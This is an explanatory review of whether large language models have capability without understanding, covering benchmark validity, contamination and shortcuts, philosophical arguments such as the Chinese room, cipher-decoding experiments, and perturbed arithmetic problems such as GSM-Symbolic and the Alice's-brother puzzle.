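# Capability without understanding in large AI models, and what it implies for forecasting future systems

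## What test scores measure and what understanding means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and often computer code, after training on a very large body of human writing. The leading models of late 2026 do work that specialists had failed to do for generations, but they also miss questions that most people answer at a glance. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it working with Anthropic's model Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann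 Hypothesis*, 2026). That same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) introduced a test that includes counting, in a picture of coffee mugs, how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Models from more than one company failed to give the correct answer, which is four.

Researchers disagree about what such pairs of results show. Some think the models have capability without understanding, meaning that they produce the right output on many hard problems without grasping the concepts involved, and that their failures on easy problems reveal this. Others think the models do grasp the concepts but apply them unreliably. The disagreement matters in practice because anyone who deploys, regulates or forecasts these systems has to guess how they will do on untested tasks, and that guess depends on what a past success is evidence of.

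### How a language model learns

Training starts with the model predicting the next word in a text by assigning a probability to every word in its vocabulary. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". A good model gives "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program, the optimizer, compares the prediction with the real next word and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network) to make the real word a little more probable. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion parameters. Strictly speaking, models predict tokens, which may be words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) shows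 how a common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness".

A model at this stage can only continue text. To turn it into an assistant, developers first train it on examples of instructions being followed. Then they pay people to pick the best of several replies from the model, and they use those choices for reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes it more likely to produce outputs that score well. Developers train a reasoning model further on solving problems, which teaches it to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so it can use the steps it has written to work out the rest. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check can score the answer without a human judge.

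Many current models also accept pictures, which the software converts into tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "large language model" for these systems too. Under this broad usage, a test of language models can include a picture of mugs.

Developers set a target, and the optimizer finds parameters that come close to it. Nobody writes down the rules of arithmetic or the meaning of "steam" at any point in this process. Keller and Eisenmann note that researchers keep failing to predict what a model can do from its objective, training data and design, so they have to find out by testing.

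Developers usually compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for example, contains more than eight thousand primary-school word problems, and FrontierMath contains hundreds of problems ranging from undergraduate to research level. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report such scores as if a score and an ability were the same thing. A model that does well on mathematics problems then counts as one that can reason mathematically, although users care only about that ability and not about the score itself.

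### Why an exam works on people

Exams work on people because examiners already know how people learn and what mistakes they make. A test of twenty fraction sums covers a tiny share of all such sums, but a teacher treats a good mark as evidence that the pupil can do the rest. The teacher is assuming, usually without saying so, that pupils who misunderstand fractions do so in a few familiar ways. A common one is to add the tops and the bottoms separately, which turns 1/2 + 1/3 into 2/5. Any question on which that habit gives a wrong answer will expose it, so the test needs only enough questions to catch the common mistakes. A pupil who passes has almost certainly learned the method, because a child couldn't pass in other ways, such as by memorising thousands of answers.

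Mitchell argues that IQ tests and the bar exam assume a candidate who has not memorised large parts of the internet. If that assumption fails, a score that predicts success in a person may predict nothing about a machine. Nobody has a list of the ways a model can misunderstand fractions, either. If a model has picked up a wrong notion that no pupil ever held, no examiner will have written a question to catch it, and the model can pass despite the error. Some researchers use the term "potemkin" for cases where a model answers the questions that would prove a person understood a concept, then misuses the concept. A model's score may still reflect its ability, but that inference needs its own support from evidence about how models go wrong.

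A test of "theory of mind", the ability to track what other people believe, shows how a premise that holds for human test-takers can fail for a model. In one classic version, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the test-taker has to say what the character thinks is inside. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, could pass. Keller and Eisenmann describe how Ullman (2023) then made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, and collected many cases in which the model still said the character expected chocolate. Ullman concluded that the model probably did not have theory of mind. Pi and colleagues (2025) found that many of these errors disappeared when the story stated that people can see through a transparent bag, so the model could often work out the belief once it was given that fact. Needing to be told the fact still shows a gap in the model's understanding,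 but not in the ability the test was meant to measure.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished competence, which is what a system knows or can do in general, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion under given conditions. Noam Chomsky drew the distinction for language. A native English speaker who stumbles over a sentence with three clauses nested inside one another still knows how clauses work, but the sentence exceeds the speaker's short-term memory. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers comparing people with machines had neglected the distinction, and that a machine's failure, even a bizarre one, can come from the conditions of the test as well as from a lack of ability.

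His first example is infants, who drop their toys as if they didn't know that unsupported objects fall. Psychologists suspected that the cause was poor hand control, so they designed a test that didn't require infants to use their hands. They showed infants a puppet stage where some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, apparently surprised.

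Image classifiers of the 2010s made some errors that looked strange partly because of how the classifiers were tested. They confidently labeled certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", and critics took this as proof that the programs saw nothing like what people see. But the classifiers had to pick from a fixed list, so they could not label a picture "black and white bars on a swirl". When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same patterns and made them choose from the classifiers' labels, people agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict.

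If every failure might be the fault of the test, no failure counts against a machine. Firestone's procedure avoids this problem by naming the possible obstacle, removing it and testing again. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which strengthened the case that chimpanzees really lack the competence. Firestone found a similar case among machines. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, which people find trivial, and all nine performed at or near chance. Blurred vision could not explain this, and neither could a restricted choice of answers, since people and networks had the same two to choose from. Those networks are now old, but a failure that persists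 after every plausible obstacle is removed is still good evidence of a missing ability.

For language models, the obstacles tend to be extra demands in the question. For example, an arithmetic test that requires an elaborate answer format also tests formatting. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* takes up Firestone's distinction and cites work by Hu and Frank in which such demands hid abilities that the models had.

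Performance can also exceed competence. Mitchell described both mismatches in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). One student knows the material but freezes in the exam, while another has memorised a textbook problem and its solution but can't solve it once the lecturer changes a detail. Marks alone do not show which student understands the material.

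### How a score can mislead

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have to argue that their questionnaires track things nobody can observe directly, such as personality traits. Kearns applies the same standard to benchmarks. Several teams have found that changing the names of the people in an arithmetic problem can change a model's score, which means the benchmark is measuring something besides arithmetic. Kearns suggests that combining many benchmarks gives a better estimate than any one of them. This is true when their errors are independent, but averaging does not remove an error that all the benchmarks share. He also found that a standard statistical method for extracting "abilities" from a large collection of scores tended to recover model size instead.

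One such shared fault is contamination, where the questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review gives the example of GPT-4, which did exceptionally well on programming problems from before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Unless the problems suddenly became harder, the most likely explanation is that the older ones, or their solutions, were in its training data.

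Even an uncontaminated test can contain a shortcut, a cue that lets a system answer correctly without the ability being tested. A neural network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy relied partly on rulers. Doctors had often placed a ruler beside malignant lesions before photographing them, so the network learned to associate rulers with cancer. Researchers can check for shortcuts with a control experiment that removes the information the system is supposed to use. Mitchell recalled in the Quanta Magazine interview that an AI system had seemed good at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers, until someone removed the diagrams and found that it could still answer from the wording of the questions. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found a similar shortcut in Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that tapped out the answers to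 sums. When Pfungst hid the questioner from view, the horse failed, because it had been reading the questioner's face.

Jaggedness is the uneven profile of a model that is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find similar or easier. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the word's history. In September 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote of a "jagged technological frontier" after an experiment in which office professionals used AI. The models handled some tasks easily and failed at others that seemed about as difficult. In July 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence", apparently without remembering the earlier paper. His example was a leading model that could solve complex mathematics problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger.

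The word "jagged" describes a model's profile of abilities but doesn't explain it, and it takes the human ordering of tasks for granted. Kelly and colleagues found that people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy, were among the models' weakest tasks. Human ability would look jagged too if tasks were ranked by how easy they are for models. Jaggedness does mean that we can't infer one of a model's abilities from another. We can assume that a person who proves theorems can also count mugs, but we have to test a model's counting separately.

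### Three senses of "understanding"

Arguments over whether models understand often go unresolved because the two sides mean different things by "understand". Mitchell mentions a philosopher who sorted understanding into 25 types. Three are enough to cover the disputes over language models, and each requires different evidence.

In the most modest sense, understanding a concept means applying it correctly across cases, including unfamiliar ones and different kinds of task. Behaviour is evidence of this kind of understanding if the cases vary enough. Mitchell reports that chatbots that write a coherent short story often fail, in odd ways, to answer questions about it. This is a failure of understanding in the modest sense, and asking for more essays on the story's theme would not have revealed it.

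In a more demanding sense, a model understands a domain if it has an internal mechanism that generalises. One example is a world model, an internal representation of how the domain works that supports correct answers to new questions about it. Behaviour is only indirect evidence of such a mechanism, because a model that has memorised enough cases can imitate a general method over any range that examiners test. Direct evidence comes from interpretability research, in which investigators examine and alter a network's internal activity. Keller and Eisenmann review findings from this research, including artificial neurons that respond to particular concepts, and circuits that carry out reasoning in several steps. Mitchell places much of her hope for a science of AI in this work, but doubts that anyone has yet found quite the right way to do it.

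Understanding can also mean grasping meaning as people do. Mitchell argues that models lack this because people learn by acting on the world with a body, are curious, and care about what happens to them, whereas a model has only predicted text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting the next word well enough forces a network to learn about the world the words describe. Benchmark scores can't settle this disagreement, because the two sides can agree on every score and still disagree about what meaning requires. Odd errors suggest that a model's inner workings differ from a person's, but the model might still grasp meaning through a different process.

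A machine can understand in the sense of performing reliably without understanding in the sense of grasping meaning as humans do. A pocket calculator adds correctly whenever the numbers fit on its display, using a method that generalises perfectly, yet hardly anyone would say that it grasps what a number is. It is therefore a mistake to infer human-like understanding from reliable performance, or to predict failures because that understanding is in doubt.

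### Three explanations to test

Three explanations compete to account for models that prove theorems and miscount mugs.

According to the first, the models have shallow competence. They succeed by relying on surface features of familiar cases, and they fail when those features change. Their successes are so impressive because the range of familiar cases has become enormous. If this is right, performance should drop when an experimenter alters a well-known problem without changing its logic, and the drop should grow with distance from the training data.

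On the rival view, the models have robust competence, meaning they still succeed when details irrelevant to the task change, and they fail because they use that competence unreliably. If so, a model would get a question wrong on one attempt and right on the next. Its errors should be scattered, and better conditions, such as more room to reason or a clearer statement of the task, should remove most of them.

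The third possibility is that a model has a patchwork of robust and shallow abilities, perhaps within the same subject. It should then fail repeatedly at the same kinds of task, whatever the conditions, while reliably succeeding at related ones.

A single experiment seldom shows whether a model has shallow competence, is capable but unreliable, or has a patchwork of abilities. A lower score on reworded problems looks like shallow competence, but if the rewording also made the problems longer or more confusing, a capable but unreliable model would also score lower. The patchwork explanation can be made to fit almost any mixture of results after the fact, so it explains them only when someone says in advance which abilities will hold up and which will fail.

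## Theories of what training produces

To predict which of a model's abilities will remain reliable, a forecaster needs a theory of what the model learns in training. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed many. Some of the best known concern only whether a machine grasps meaning and imply nothing about its errors. Others imply that errors should disappear as models grow, and still others that errors should persist in particular areas.

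### Rule books, tables and an octopus

John Searle's target in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) was a Yale program that answered questions about restaurant stories. Given a story about a man who storms out when his hamburger arrives burned, it could answer correctly that the man did not eat it. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. People outside pass in a story and questions about it, all in Chinese, and a rule book in English tells him which shapes to hand back in response to which shapes. Even if the rules were so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, he would still understand no Chinese. Since a computer does only what he does in the room, he concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

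One common reply is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system, including the rule book and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, leave the room and do all the work in his head, and still not know what a single character meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a counter-example by the philosopher David Cole, in which a man's neurons are each conscious and think only in Chinese. Together they could still produce a man who understands English, so a system may understand something even if whatever carries out its steps does not. Other critics proposed putting the program in a robot with a camera and limbs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reports Searle's answer that some symbols would now come from the camera and others would move the legs, but he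 would still only be following rules about shapes.

Searle's argument assumes a system that answers perfectly, so neither a model's mistakes, such as miscounting mugs, nor a flawless record would be evidence for or against it. The argument is about whether a system grasps meaning as people do, and someone forecasting errors can set it aside whether or not it is right.

The philosopher Ned Block described an even simpler machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into a fixed time. The machine finds one that begins with the conversation so far and prints its next line. It would converse well, although the programmers did all the thinking. The obvious objection is that the machine would be too large to build. If each word had only ten sensible successors, there would be 10^100 conversations of a hundred words, and the observable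 universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Block replied that the machine only has to be conceivable to show that intelligent behaviour is different from intelligence.

Real models, even those with hundreds of billions of parameters, are far too small to store an answer to every question people might ask. A model that answers well over such a range must therefore compute at least some answers by methods that each cover many cases. It might still have memorised many other answers, and its methods might work only over a narrow range.

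The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone, and they used a thought experiment to illustrate how such a system would fail. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, chat through an undersea cable. A clever octopus that has never seen land taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in their messages. It then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the islanders. Small talk goes well, since a reply that resembles earlier ones is usually good enough. Then the other islander reports that an angry bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything outside the messages, so it can't work out a useful answer.

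Their argument implies that a model will fail when a good reply depends on how things work and nothing in its training text resembles the situation. This is hard to test now because the training text covers so many situations, including bear attacks. Developers also train models on pictures, so a model that miscounts mugs in a photograph has had more than form to learn from, unlike the octopus.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning made a stronger forecast in a 2022 essay quoted in The Yale Review. They wrote that a system trained only on language would never approximate human intelligence, however long it trained. They attributed this limit to language itself, which conveys little without the practical knowledge that speakers and listeners already share. If they are right, such systems should keep making errors about the physical world however much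 text developers add to the training data.

### Why prediction might require understanding

The opposing argument starts from the same training task. Ilya Sutskever illustrates it with a detective novel that ends just as the detective is about to name the culprit. To predict the name, a reader has to follow the plot, the clues and the characters' motives. Early in training, a network improves quickly by learning common phrases, but those gains run out, and it can then improve only by representing more of what the text describes. If this argument is right, errors should decrease as prediction improves, and researchers should find world models inside the networks.

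Critics often object that predicting the next word is too simple a goal to produce anything like thought. Keller and Eisenmann reply that evolution has an equally simple goal, survival and reproduction, and that it produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. This shows that a simple goal can produce complex processing, but not that training has done so in any given case. Sutskever's argument also has a gap, because perfect prediction might require understanding the plot, but training stops well short of perfection. Grammar and genre are enough to predict most of the words in a detective novel, and the word that depends on solving the crime may appear only once. Training therefore pushes the model much harder to get the common words right than to get the revealing word right. Sutskever has since said that models generalise much worse than people.

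Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended the models differently in *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022). They argued that a word's meaning comes largely from how its concept relates to other concepts, which philosophers call its conceptual role. People know what "unicorn" means without having met one, for example, because they know how the concept relates to others such as horse, horn and myth. The octopus argument assumes instead that a word gets its meaning from a link to something outside language. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, a model trained on text could acquire a good deal of meaning. They added that nobody can tell whether a model has done so from its design, data or training goal, so investigators have to look at how its internal states relate to one another.

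### Competence without comprehension

Termites build mounds with shafts and chambers, though no termite has a plan of the mound. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this competence without comprehension and thought it was normal in nature. In his view, comprehension is built out of competences and so comes in degrees. If he was right, larger models should gain it gradually. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he also warned that people would overestimate how much their tools comprehend and give them decisions they are not competent to make.

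Dennett's view leaves open which competences will be missing. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, offers a way to find out, along with a general theory of cases like the rulers in the skin photographs. It sorts the rules a network might learn by how widely each one works. Some rules fit only the training examples. A shortcut also works on new examples from the same source, and the intended rule works on examples from elsewhere too. A network that identifies cows by the grass around them will pass a test of ordinary cow photographs and fail when a cow stands on a beach. Developers usually draw their test questions from the same source as the training data, so both the shortcut and the intended rule pass the test, and nothing steers the optimizer toward the intended rule if the shortcut is easier to learn.

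More data can remove a shortcut, because a large enough collection of photographs will include cows on beaches. But the model may then learn another cue that works on the larger collection. On this theory, as models grow, their errors shift to cases that are rarer and harder for testers to think of.

A reader can guess what a sentence means from what usually happens, without following its grammar. In "the dog the cat chased ran away", this shortcut would suggest that the dog did the chasing, when in fact the cat did. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on nested sentences like this one, some plausible and some implausible. On the hard questions about very complex sentences, Claude got 18% right for plausible sentences and 16% for implausible ones. With its reasoning mode on, it got 59% and 61%. Writing out steps evidently helps a model follow the grammar. People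 also lose track of deeply nested sentences, so the remaining errors are poor evidence of a failing specific to machines, although the paper treats them as a basic limit on how models process structure.

### The cipher experiments

The theory with the most direct experimental tests is that next-word prediction leaves traces in a model's behavior. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model to the human back, which aches partly because it evolved in animals that walked on four legs. Because models learn to predict internet text, they should do better on tasks that are common in that text and on questions whose answers are likely strings of words, even when neither the task's frequency nor the answer's likelihood affects which answer is correct.

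A shift cipher gives a clean test. The writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so that a shift of 1 turns "cat" into "dbu", and the reader shifts the letters back. Anyone who can decode a shift of 13 can decode a shift of 12, but a shift of 13 appears over a hundred times as often online, because people on forums use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

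McCoy and colleagues tested all 25 shifts, each time telling the model the shift and giving it an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 (Julius Caesar's cipher) and at least half with a shift of 13, but less than 3% with any other shift. Difficulty can't explain why a model would succeed at 1 and 3 but fail at 2. GPT-4's better results on 1 and 3 than on 13 fit the theory less well, because 13 was by far the most common shift in the web text that the researchers counted. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents.

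In a control experiment on sorting, GPT-4 was much less accurate in reverse order only when that order was also unusual. It put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. With numbers, where ascending and descending order come up about equally often, it scored 82% and 80%.

The likelihood of the answer had a separate effect. With the shift held at 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences with their words scrambled. Bayes' rule shows why this might happen:

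P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer)

Only one answer fits a given cipher text, so the first factor on the right should be enough to determine it. But if a model estimates that factor imperfectly, several answers remain possible, and the second factor favours whichever is the most ordinary English. The apocalypse sentence is fluent and wrong, which is the kind of error this account predicts. McCoy and colleagues did not suppose that a model literally performs this calculation. They claimed only that rare cases are harder for models, not impossible.

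Part of GPT-4's trouble came from having to answer at once. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had it decode single words one letter at a time. Its average accuracy over the 25 shifts rose to 32%, from zero on most of them. When they replaced the letters with numbers, which left only the arithmetic, GPT-4 was nearly perfect, so it could do the calculation but did not apply it reliably to letters. Its accuracy fell as the shift grew, then rose again between 20 and 25, where going forward through the alphabet is quicker than going back. A system that had only memorised examples would not produce that curve. But accuracy also spiked at 13, even though that shift takes the most steps, and it ranged from 26% for unlikely words to 70% for likely ones. The researchers concluded that the model combined memorisation with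 a real but error-prone form of reasoning.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of each task. To check whether those tests were too easy to show a difference, the researchers used questions with less likely answers, and o1 then decoded the common shift of 13 better than the rare shift of 12. It also used many more reasoning tokens for the rare shift, even where its accuracy was the same. Its accuracy still depended heavily on the likelihood of the answer, rising from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. o1 did almost as well on the least likely answers as GPT-4 had on the most likely, but the gap between its own accuracy on the two was no smaller than GPT-4's.

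*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports newer scores over all 25 shifts. OpenAI's o3-mini, on its highest reasoning setting, decoded 98.4% of the words, compared with 44% for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model without reasoning training. The tests used only likely words, so the result shows that rare shifts are no longer much of an obstacle, but not how models do when the answer is unlikely. With a different prompt, the same o3-mini scored 25%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to answers in the wrong format, so anyone who saw only that score would badly underestimate the model.

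A test with no correct answer reveals a model's underlying preference. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models strings of random letters and measured how likely each model considered each possible shift. The letters gave no reason to prefer any shift, but all three models had clear favourites. One strongly preferred a single shift, perhaps because Caesar's cipher is the standard textbook example. The experiments don't show whether the leading models of late 2026 still have the weakness, because these three models have only one to four billion parameters and o3-mini, the strongest in the cipher tests, dates from January 2025. On o1, the effect disappeared from easy questions but came back on harder ones, so newer models may also show it only on harder questions.

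### Cognitive dark matter

Another theory concerns what the training data leave out. Text records what people wrote and seldom how they came to write it. A finished essay does not show the openings that its author threw away, or the moment when she realised that she had misread the question. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, use that name for brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. Training data contain little trace of these functions, so models should learn them poorly. The paper names six areas:

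- metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking
- cognitive flexibility, which includes dropping a strategy that isn't working
- lifelong learning
- abductive reasoning, the leap from observations to a new explanation
- social and common-sense reasoning
- emotional intelligence

As an example, Mineault and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all leading models in late 2025, to build a web page for practising three chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for the board and the draggable pieces, but the positions were most often invalid. In a longer session, Claude kept proposing bad positions after repeated feedback, although it had already loaded a chess library that could have checked them. Mineault and colleagues see this as a failure of metacognition and flexibility, since a novice programmer would at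 least have tried the page out. They expected later models not to have this particular fault.

Mineault and colleagues also offer statistical evidence. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes at a given success rate. If a model fails at a constant rate λ per minute, its chance of completing a task of length t is e^(−λt), and its 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, of its 50% horizon. For leading models since GPT-4 the ratio has been about 0.2, and for people it is 0.04. A lower ratio means that success falls off more slowly as tasks get longer. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, the 50% horizon grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio hardly changed. The researchers take this to mean that newer models make fewer mistakes per step but have not become better at recovering from them, as people do. The low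 human ratio could also come from mixing experts with weaker workers in the group, because the experts would finish most of the long tasks even if nobody ever corrected a mistake.

The claim that missing data cause the gaps is less well supported. Mineault and colleagues classified the 37 benchmarks that accompanied the three companies' model launches and found that very few tested the neglected abilities. This shows that developers seldom measure those abilities, which could hide a weakness without causing it. The theory's great merit is that it identifies the weak areas in advance. However, the mug errors need another explanation, because counting mugs is not among those areas and the classification of abilities that the paper adopts lists visual perception as already mastered by AI.

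A rival view emphasizes reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the result. On this view, models should become very reliable at tasks such as proofs and programs and improve more slowly at tasks where success is a matter of judgement. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found a pattern of this kind, in which reasoning models were nearly perfect where everyday reasoning agrees with textbook logic and much worse where the two diverge. For example, if a parent says "if you finish your homework, you can watch television", a child will conclude that not finishing it means no television, but that does not follow in textbook logic.

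The two theories often agree, because an ability that leaves little trace in behaviour is usually hard to score as well. They disagree about abilities such as noticing one's own mistakes while writing a program. Few people write down how they do this, so under the dark-matter theory the ability should develop later than others. But reinforcement learning rewards programs that work, so it should teach a model to catch its errors. The chess page is a good test because software can check whether a position is valid.

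### What each theory implies for larger models

| Theory | Errors in larger models | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Searle's room and Block's table | No forecast | No test score could |
| Bender and Koller | Stay in situations unlike any in the training text | A model trained only on text solves new practical problems |
| LeCun and Browning | Stay in knowledge of the physical world, if training uses language alone | A model trained only on text matches people there |
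| Sutskever | Vanish as prediction improves | Prediction improves but errors about the world do not decline |
| Piantadosi and Hill | No direct forecast | A model's internal states do not relate to one another as the concepts do |
| Dennett | Shrink gradually, in no stated order | Comprehension arrives all at once |
| Shortcut learning | Move to cases where the newest shortcut fails | Scores hold up whenever testers remove the cues |
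| McCoy and colleagues | Move to rarer tasks and less likely answers | Common and rare cases prove equally hard, even on difficult questions |
| Cognitive dark matter | Stay in the six named areas | Those areas improve as fast as the rest without new kinds of data |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable results | Vanish where a computer can check the answer, and stay longer elsewhere | Both kinds of task improve equally fast |

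## Experiments that alter a familiar problem

Researchers test for shallow competence by taking a problem that models solve, changing a detail that should make no difference, such as a name or a number, and measuring how far accuracy falls. In the cipher experiments, the detail was the size of the shift.

A large drop in score on the altered version shows that the original score overstated how well the model handles problems of that kind, but the drop can have several causes. The altered version may need harder arithmetic, or its wording may allow a second reading. A reasoning model may reach its token limit before it finishes an answer. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), Phi4-reasoning-plus often exceeded the limit even on moderately sized logic puzzles, leaving its answers cut off or unreadable. Contamination also causes drops, because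 a model that remembers the original answers will do worse on any new question. In that case the altered score is the fairer measure of ability, and it may still be high.

### School arithmetic from templates

The best-known experiment of this kind came from Apple in October 2024. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) turned 100 problems from the primary-school benchmark GSM8K into templates. In one original problem, Sophie has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew, and a tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62, so the tube held 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls. The template keeps the sentences and the relation between the quantities, while a program fills in a new name, relative and set of numbers. The researchers tested 25 models on 50 versions of each problem, or 5,000 questions in all.

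Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 87% on the originals and averaged 79% on the new versions, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82%. Changing the names in a problem lowered scores only slightly, while changing the numbers lowered them more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. They also wrote that every model scored lower on the new versions, but in their charts GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the new versions, and Llama 3 8B did slightly better on the new ones.

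Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the models. An average over 5,000 answers looks precise, but the 50 versions of a problem tend to be hard or easy together, so they carry much less information than 50 separate problems would. The reanalysis therefore gave each problem its own baseline difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = aᵢ + b·V + c·γ

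Here aᵢ is the baseline for problem i, V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and γ is the sum of the logarithms of the numbers in the question, a measure of how large they are. Without the γ term, the effect of a new version was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models.

The new versions also contained larger numbers, although the Apple team had meant to match the originals. In Sophie's problem, for example, the original total is 62 and the answer is 14, but the template draws totals between 100 and 500 and answers between 85 and 200. After adjusting for the size of the numbers, four of the eight drops were no longer statistically significant. Those drops may still be real, since 100 problems are too few to detect a drop of a point or two. But the harder arithmetic makes such small drops poor evidence that models can't reason.

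### The five small kiwis

A second Apple experiment, which added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer, had much larger effects. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of these are a bit smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. A solver who subtracts them gets 185. Clauses like this cut accuracy by up to 65%. GPT-4o's accuracy, which had barely changed with the new names and numbers, fell from 95% to 63%.

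*DIMSUM* (2025) reports that even o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed on this type of problem. When the researchers added an outline that marked the remark about small kiwis as background, all the Llama models they tested got the right answer, including the much weaker Llama 2 13B. Those models could evidently do the sum but had lacked the judgement to ignore the remark, and the outline supplied most of that judgement.

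A model has some reason to take the remark into account, since people, including the writers of school problems, usually mention a detail because it matters. A rerun in March 2026 tested how much of the drop comes from this. Apple had not released its questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, 945 of them usable. Many were ambiguous. In one, three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which plausibly changes his total. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed nearly the drop that Apple had reported when all the clauses were included. GPT-5.5 then removed every clause that a sensible solver might take into account. On the remaining 117 questions, the models lost at most two points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

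This result weakens Apple's conclusion a good deal, but the filter may have favored the models. GPT-5.5 could have removed clauses that confuse language models but that a person would dismiss at once, perhaps including the remark about small kiwis. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) offers some independent support for the result. It altered the same 100 GSM8K problems in seven ways, each at several strengths, and found that irrelevant context made only GPT-4o-mini collapse.

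### Alice's brother

A problem with small numbers and no irrelevant remarks avoids most of these difficulties. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, told models that Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and asked how many sisters Alice's brother has. His sisters are Alice's M sisters and Alice herself, so the answer is M + 1. No number in the problem is above seven. The researchers gave each model every version at least 30 times.

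GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and nearly always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Averaged over four such versions of the problem, GPT-4o got 59% right, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models scored below 40%, and many never gave a correct answer.

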